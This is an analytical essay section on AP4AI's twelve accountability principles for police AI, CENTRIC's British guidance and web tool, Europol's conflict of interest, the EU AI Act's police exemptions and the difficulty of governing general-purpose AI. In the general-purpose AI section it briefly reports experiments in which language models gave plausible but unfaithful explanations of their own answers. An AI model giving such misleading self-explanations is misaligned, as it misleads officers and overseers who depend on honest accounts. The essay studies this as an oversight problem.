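A more basic criticism of the early lists was that nobody could act on them. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji et al., 2020) reported the criticism that AI principles were vague and gave people little or no means of holding anyone to account. It proposed an internal audit that a company would carry out before launching a system, producing documents at each stage. *Actionable Principles for Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Stix, 2021) found that ethics principles often fail to make it into government policy. Stix studied how the EU's expert group had worked and recommended that anyone writing such principles survey the existing landscape, involve people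 from many sectors, and provide mechanisms for putting the principles into practice.

AP4AI does well by Stix's standard. Its research and consultations cover the first two recommendations, and its self-assessment tool meets the third by producing an AI Accountability Agreement, which records how a force meets the twelve principles. The tool was not entirely new, because the EU group had included an assessment list in its 2019 guidelines. Enough similar tools soon existed for *Putting AI Ethics to Work* to review them as a group and compare them with established audit and impact assessment methods.

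Bayerl makes a stronger claim for accountability itself, that it is "bound to enforceable obligations and thus actionable". This is persuasive for some of the twelve principles, where AP4AI has replaced a question about values with one about institutions, which is usually easier to check. People can argue for years about whether a face-matching tool is fair, but they can quickly find out whether a regulator has the power to demand its search log. Independence is similar, since anyone can look up who appointed the reviewers and who pays them.

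Other principles are as vague as those in the earlier lists. As with constructiveness, no test can show whether a force is "continually" willing to change, and the demand for evidence good enough to inspire confidence does not specify whose confidence counts. The one-sentence definitions also set no deadlines for answering requests and no minimum accuracy. CENTRIC's 2025 guidance adds some of the missing detail for British forces, with step-by-step recommendations. Bayerl, Lawlor and Akhgar (2026), two of whom helped write AP4AI, return to ethics itself in *Operational ethics guidelines on use cases related to human behaviour and cognition*, which develops concrete guidelines from particular uses of AI. This approach is sensible because explainability, for example, means something different for an analyst's face-matching tool than for software that answers emergency calls.

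## Can the principles hold a police force to account?

The twelve principles affect a police force only when somebody applies them to a particular system. AP4AI provides a self-assessment tool and the AI Accountability Agreement for this purpose. CENTRIC's later British project, AIPAS, offers written guidance and a web application. All of these are voluntary, so accountability depends heavily on what the law and outside bodies can add.

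### The AI Accountability Agreement

In the process Sheffield Hallam University outlines, a force that plans to use an AI system works through the self-assessment tool, identifies any shortcomings and improves the system before putting it into operation. If the force meets the principles, it gets the agreement, which it can show to others.

The word "agreement" suggests two parties, but the university mentions only the police. It doesn't say who signs the document, whether a regulator has to approve it, or what happens if the force breaks it. If only the chief constable signs, the agreement is a promise the force makes to itself. If an oversight body signs too, it could hold the force to specific commitments, such as a maximum error rate or a date for the next review.

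CENTRIC and Europol announced the first version of the tool at a European Commission workshop in Brussels on 23 March 2023. About 90 people from the EU's security community attended, and CENTRIC told them that organisations could use the tool to assess their accountability at every stage of a system's life. The project's slides from the workshop list eight headings alongside the principles: AI system and tools, data, laws and regulations, oversight and redress, accountability evidence, risk assessment, stakeholders, and awareness and learning. These were probably the sections a force had to fill in, because CENTRIC's British tool has almost the same eight.

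A second tool, CC4AI, followed for the AI Act. Europol's *AI and policing* (2024) describes it as a step-by-step compliance checker that helps a force judge whether a current or planned system meets the Act. Europol developed it with CENTRIC and four EU agencies, and promised internal security bodies free access. Officials discussed its progress at Europol's headquarters in April 2024, according to Statewatch. The two tools test different things, so a force could comply with the Act and still fail AP4AI's pluralism principle by giving local communities no say.

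### The British guidance and web application

CENTRIC's guidance of May 2025 is much more specific. It turns the principles, some of them renamed, into eight themes, each with a series of steps.

| Theme | Example of what a force should do |
|---|---|
| AI system | Justify choosing AI over conventional methods, and record how staff can override it |
| Data | Find out where the training data came from and how the developer selected and labelled it |
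| Laws and regulations | Have a lawyer review the system, and review it again when the law changes |
| Risk assessment and management | Keep a register that rates each risk by likelihood and severity |
| Oversight and redress | Set deadlines for answering complaints, and have someone new review the decision |
| Stakeholders | Work out whom the system affects, and check that they understood what the force told them |
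| Accountability evidence | Decide what to record, how long to keep it and who may see it |
| Adaptability and learning | Train all staff in the basics, and pass on lessons to developers |

Each theme comes with duties for buying or developing a system, for using it, and for replacing or retiring it. Under oversight and redress, the force first puts someone in charge of complaints and builds a way to correct mistakes into the system's design. While the system is in use, the force keeps in touch with oversight bodies and checks that the complaints process works. Before retiring the system, it notifies those bodies, resolves any outstanding complaints and archives the decision logs. The archive could matter years later if someone appeals against a conviction that relied on the system.

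CENTRIC also gives each group of readers its own questions. It asks chief officers whether they have named one person accountable for managing the risks. It asks officers and staff who use the system whether they know when to overrule it and when to report a concern. It asks oversight bodies whether their own staff understand the technology well enough to examine it. This last question is particularly useful because a regulator with full legal powers can still miss a fault it doesn't understand.

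The advice on public opinion is weaker. CENTRIC tells forces to identify people's concerns and deal with them "before they become an issue (control the narrative)", and to have a contingency communication plan in case many people oppose a system. It also suggests addressing concerns through the system's design, but this step doesn't mention dropping the system. A force could follow this advice and treat opposition as a publicity problem, which is hard to reconcile with giving affected groups a real voice.

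The web application turns the themes into more than 120 questions. The version AIPAS showed in March 2025 linked questions to the principles, let several people add notes and produced a PDF of the answers. Bayerl later described a version that time-stamps every edit, links answers to supporting documents and preserves the history when CENTRIC changes the questions. It also produces reports for a force's board and, "where appropriate", for the public. The time stamps are valuable because they make it harder to rewrite the file after a scandal. An investigator could see whether the force checked for bias before deployment or only after a newspaper made enquiries.

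Fraser Sampson, a former UK biometrics commissioner who is now a professor at CENTRIC, writes in *AI is coming to policing* that the Metropolitan Police helped to design the British tool. But in their published accounts, CENTRIC, Europol and Sampson name no force that has completed an AI Accountability Agreement or a British assessment, let alone one that changed or abandoned a system as a result. Forces may be using the tools privately. Bayerl has written that many of the British project's conversations and findings are too security-sensitive to share. That is understandable, but the public can't hold a force to an unpublished assessment.

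### Can a voluntary scheme constrain the police?

The forces that most need scrutiny are probably the least likely to volunteer for it, and those that do volunteer assess themselves. CENTRIC's partial answer is that an oversight body can put the questions in the guidance to any force, even one that hasn't used the tool. A written assessment can also be used against the force that wrote it. Since the Court of Appeal's ruling on South Wales Police, failing to investigate possible bias can be unlawful, so a blank answer about bias could help someone suing the force. Self-assessment is therefore much more useful if an outsider reads the results, but the scheme doesn't guarantee that any outsider will.

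The public seems to want something stronger. CENTRIC surveyed 10,114 people between April and June 2025 and asked whether accountability processes should be mandatory before police deploy an AI system. By Bayerl's count, 75.5% said yes, combining "absolutely" (51.3%) and "considerably" (24.2%). Only 19.3% thought there was sufficient accountability when police use AI, but that figure also combines the top two answers. Another 39.0% said accountability was "somewhat" sufficient, and including them would raise the total to about 58%. The demand for a mandatory process is much clearer than the dissatisfaction with current arrangements, although respondents did not specifically endorse AP4AI or its British successor.

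Europol has a conflict of interest because it helped write the principles and uses the kind of technology they cover. It supported the French and Dutch operation against EncroChat, an encrypted phone network, in which investigators intercepted, shared and analysed more than 115 million conversations. In its policy on machine learning tools, Europol notes that countries without the expertise to analyse large datasets might turn to it for help.

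A defender could reply that police are more likely to accept rules that police helped to write, and that the EU's fundamental rights agency advised on these rules. Europol also doesn't decide whether a force has met the principles. If it did, it would fail AP4AI's own test of independence. The bigger risk is in what the project chose to leave out, such as an explicit option to refuse a technology.

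This conflict will matter more if Europol grows. In 2026 the European Commission proposed widening the agency's powers, after a 2025 strategy promised to make it more operational. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees Europol's handling of personal data, is independent and can issue binding orders. In January 2022 it ordered Europol to delete data that the agency had held for more than six months without establishing whether the people concerned had any link to crime. But lawmakers amended the Europol law, and the new version, which came into force that June, let the agency continue processing much of the data. The supervisor went to court, arguing that lawmakers had retroactively undone its order.

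Most overseers of police AI need legislation to get that kind of power. CENTRIC's guidance gives a good example of what such a power can do. The Metropolitan Police's Gangs Violence Matrix was a database that scored people for their risk of gang violence. The UK's data protection regulator agreed that the database had a legitimate purpose but found that the force was using it unlawfully and more widely than necessary. The regulator issued an enforcement notice, and the force removed hundreds of people from the database and eventually closed it. A list of principles could have helped the regulator decide what to ask, but the notice worked because a statute gave the regulator the power to enforce it.

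The principles can still create some obligations without new legislation if a force writes them into the contracts and internal policies that CENTRIC recommends. English courts generally expect public bodies to follow their published policies unless they have a good reason not to, so a force that published a promise to give records to a review panel and then broke it could face a legal challenge.

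CENTRIC admits that complete independence inside a force is almost impossible, so internal review alone could not hold a force to account. Its guidance also lists outside bodies, including the police inspectorate, the complaints watchdog, the Information Commissioner and locally elected policing bodies. When a force can't share information openly, CENTRIC says independent assessors with security clearance should still examine the system. This arrangement is sensible because internal reviewers can catch mistakes early, while outsiders are better placed to judge whether the force should be using the system at all.

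### What the AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act is legally binding, unlike AP4AI. It bans police from predicting that someone will commit a crime solely by profiling them or assessing their personality. It also bans anyone from building face recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting images from the internet or security cameras. Police may not use live face recognition in public places except for listed purposes, such as finding victims, preventing a terrorist attack or locating suspects in serious crimes. Even then, national law must allow it, the force must assess the effect on fundamental rights, and a judge or independent authority must authorise the use, within 24 hours if the case is urgent.

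Other tools, including those that profile suspects or assess the reliability of evidence, count as high-risk and must pass an assessment of whether they conform to the Act. For biometric identification, two trained people must normally confirm a match before police act on it. A force that searches recorded footage for a known suspect must request authorisation within 48 hours. But Europol explains that a force needs no authorisation to make a first identification of a potential suspect from facts directly linked to the crime. That exception would probably cover the most common use of a face-matching tool, which is identifying an unknown person in a camera still.

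There are many more exceptions. In an emergency, police can start using some high-risk systems before getting approval, but they must stop and discard the results if approval is later refused. National law can remove the two-person check if lawmakers consider it disproportionate. Developers can decide for themselves that a tool poses too little risk to count as high-risk, unless it profiles people. The Commission's original proposal treated crime analytics and deepfake detection as high-risk, but the final law doesn't.

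Statewatch's *Automating authority* criticises these security exemptions in detail and describes a "silicon curtain" of secrecy. For example, developers and public authorities generally have to register high-risk systems in a public EU database, but systems for policing, migration and border control go into a non-public section, which regulators can still inspect. Under AP4AI's transparency principle, the public would also need enough information to judge the police.

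Much of this law isn't in force yet. A July 2026 amendment postponed the duties for high-risk uses such as policing to 2 December 2027, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. These duties include the authorisation rule for recorded footage and the two-person check, but the bans already apply. The Act doesn't cover British forces, though CENTRIC warns that they may have to follow it when they work with European partners.

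A force can therefore apply the voluntary principles now instead of waiting for December 2027, and it can apply them to tools that the Act regulates lightly. Crime analytics software may not be high-risk in law, for example, but AP4AI would still require the force to produce evidence that it works and let outsiders examine it. The principles are least useful where a force wants to use a legal exemption, because only its own commitment prevents it from doing so.

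### The problem of general-purpose AI

Both the Act and the principles are easier to apply to a tool with one job. Relins and Birks (2026), in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, argue that police safeguards were developed around such tools and don't work for general-purpose AI. By this they mean large language models that can attempt almost any task someone describes in words. They don't discuss AP4AI or AIPAS, but their argument applies to several of the twelve principles.

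A face-matching tool is either right or wrong about who is in a picture, so a force can count its errors and compare them by sex or ethnic group. A model that summarises a witness statement is harder to test, because every sentence in the summary can be true and the summary can still mislead by leaving something out. Bias is also harder to find. The model might describe one group's behaviour as "aggressive" and another's as "distressed", and no error rate would reveal it. This is a serious problem for the principle of robust evidence, because it is unclear how a force would carry out CENTRIC's checks for bias on thousands of pages of prose.

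Explainability suffers in a different way, because a language model readily generates explanations of its own answers, and these can be wrong. Relins and Birks cite experiments in which models produced plausible reasons for an answer that did not reflect what had actually led to it. An officer who passes on such an explanation may sincerely believe that the force has met the principle. Compellability is also harder to meet if a force uses a commercial model over the internet, because the force can give a regulator its own instructions and logs but not access to the model's internal workings.

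Their most troubling argument is about human review, which CENTRIC requires for all AI that affects the public. An analyst can check a face match against other facts, such as where the suspect was that day. But to check an AI summary properly, the analyst has to read the original documents, which is the work the summary was supposed to save. A force therefore has to give up some of the time saved or some of the checking. Telling officers to be careful doesn't solve this, so the conduct principle offers little protection.

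The universality principle is harder to meet because new uses take almost no effort to create. An officer can turn a drafting assistant into a tool for ranking reports of domestic abuse by typing a new instruction, and nobody may think to assess it. CENTRIC's warning about mission creep applies here, but its process starts with a defined system and a stated need. The learning principle is also harder to meet, since what a force learns about one version of a model may not hold for the next.

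Relins and Birks conclude that police should prefer narrow tools where they can and pause operational use of general-purpose models until researchers have developed suitable tests for particular police tasks. They want an independent national body with the power to decide when the evidence is good enough and to suspend a system if it changes.

They probably overstate how little a force can test. If a model only extracts phone numbers from seized messages, staff can check a sample and count the mistakes. Even for summaries, a force could give the same case files to experienced analysts and to the model, then have other analysts look for important omissions in both sets of summaries. Human summaries contain errors too, and few forces are likely to have measured them. But the test would cover only that task and that version of the model, so the force would have to repeat it for each new use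 and each significant update. A force that can't do this has no good evidence that the system works, even if it answers all 120 questions.

The argument is much weaker against the principles about who holds power. A citizens' panel can discuss a language model as easily as a face-matching tool, and a regulator doesn't need to understand a model's inner workings to order a force to stop using it. Independence and enforceability become more important, because someone has to decide what to do when the technical evidence is poor. The regulator Relins and Birks propose would meet both principles, but creating it would require a law.
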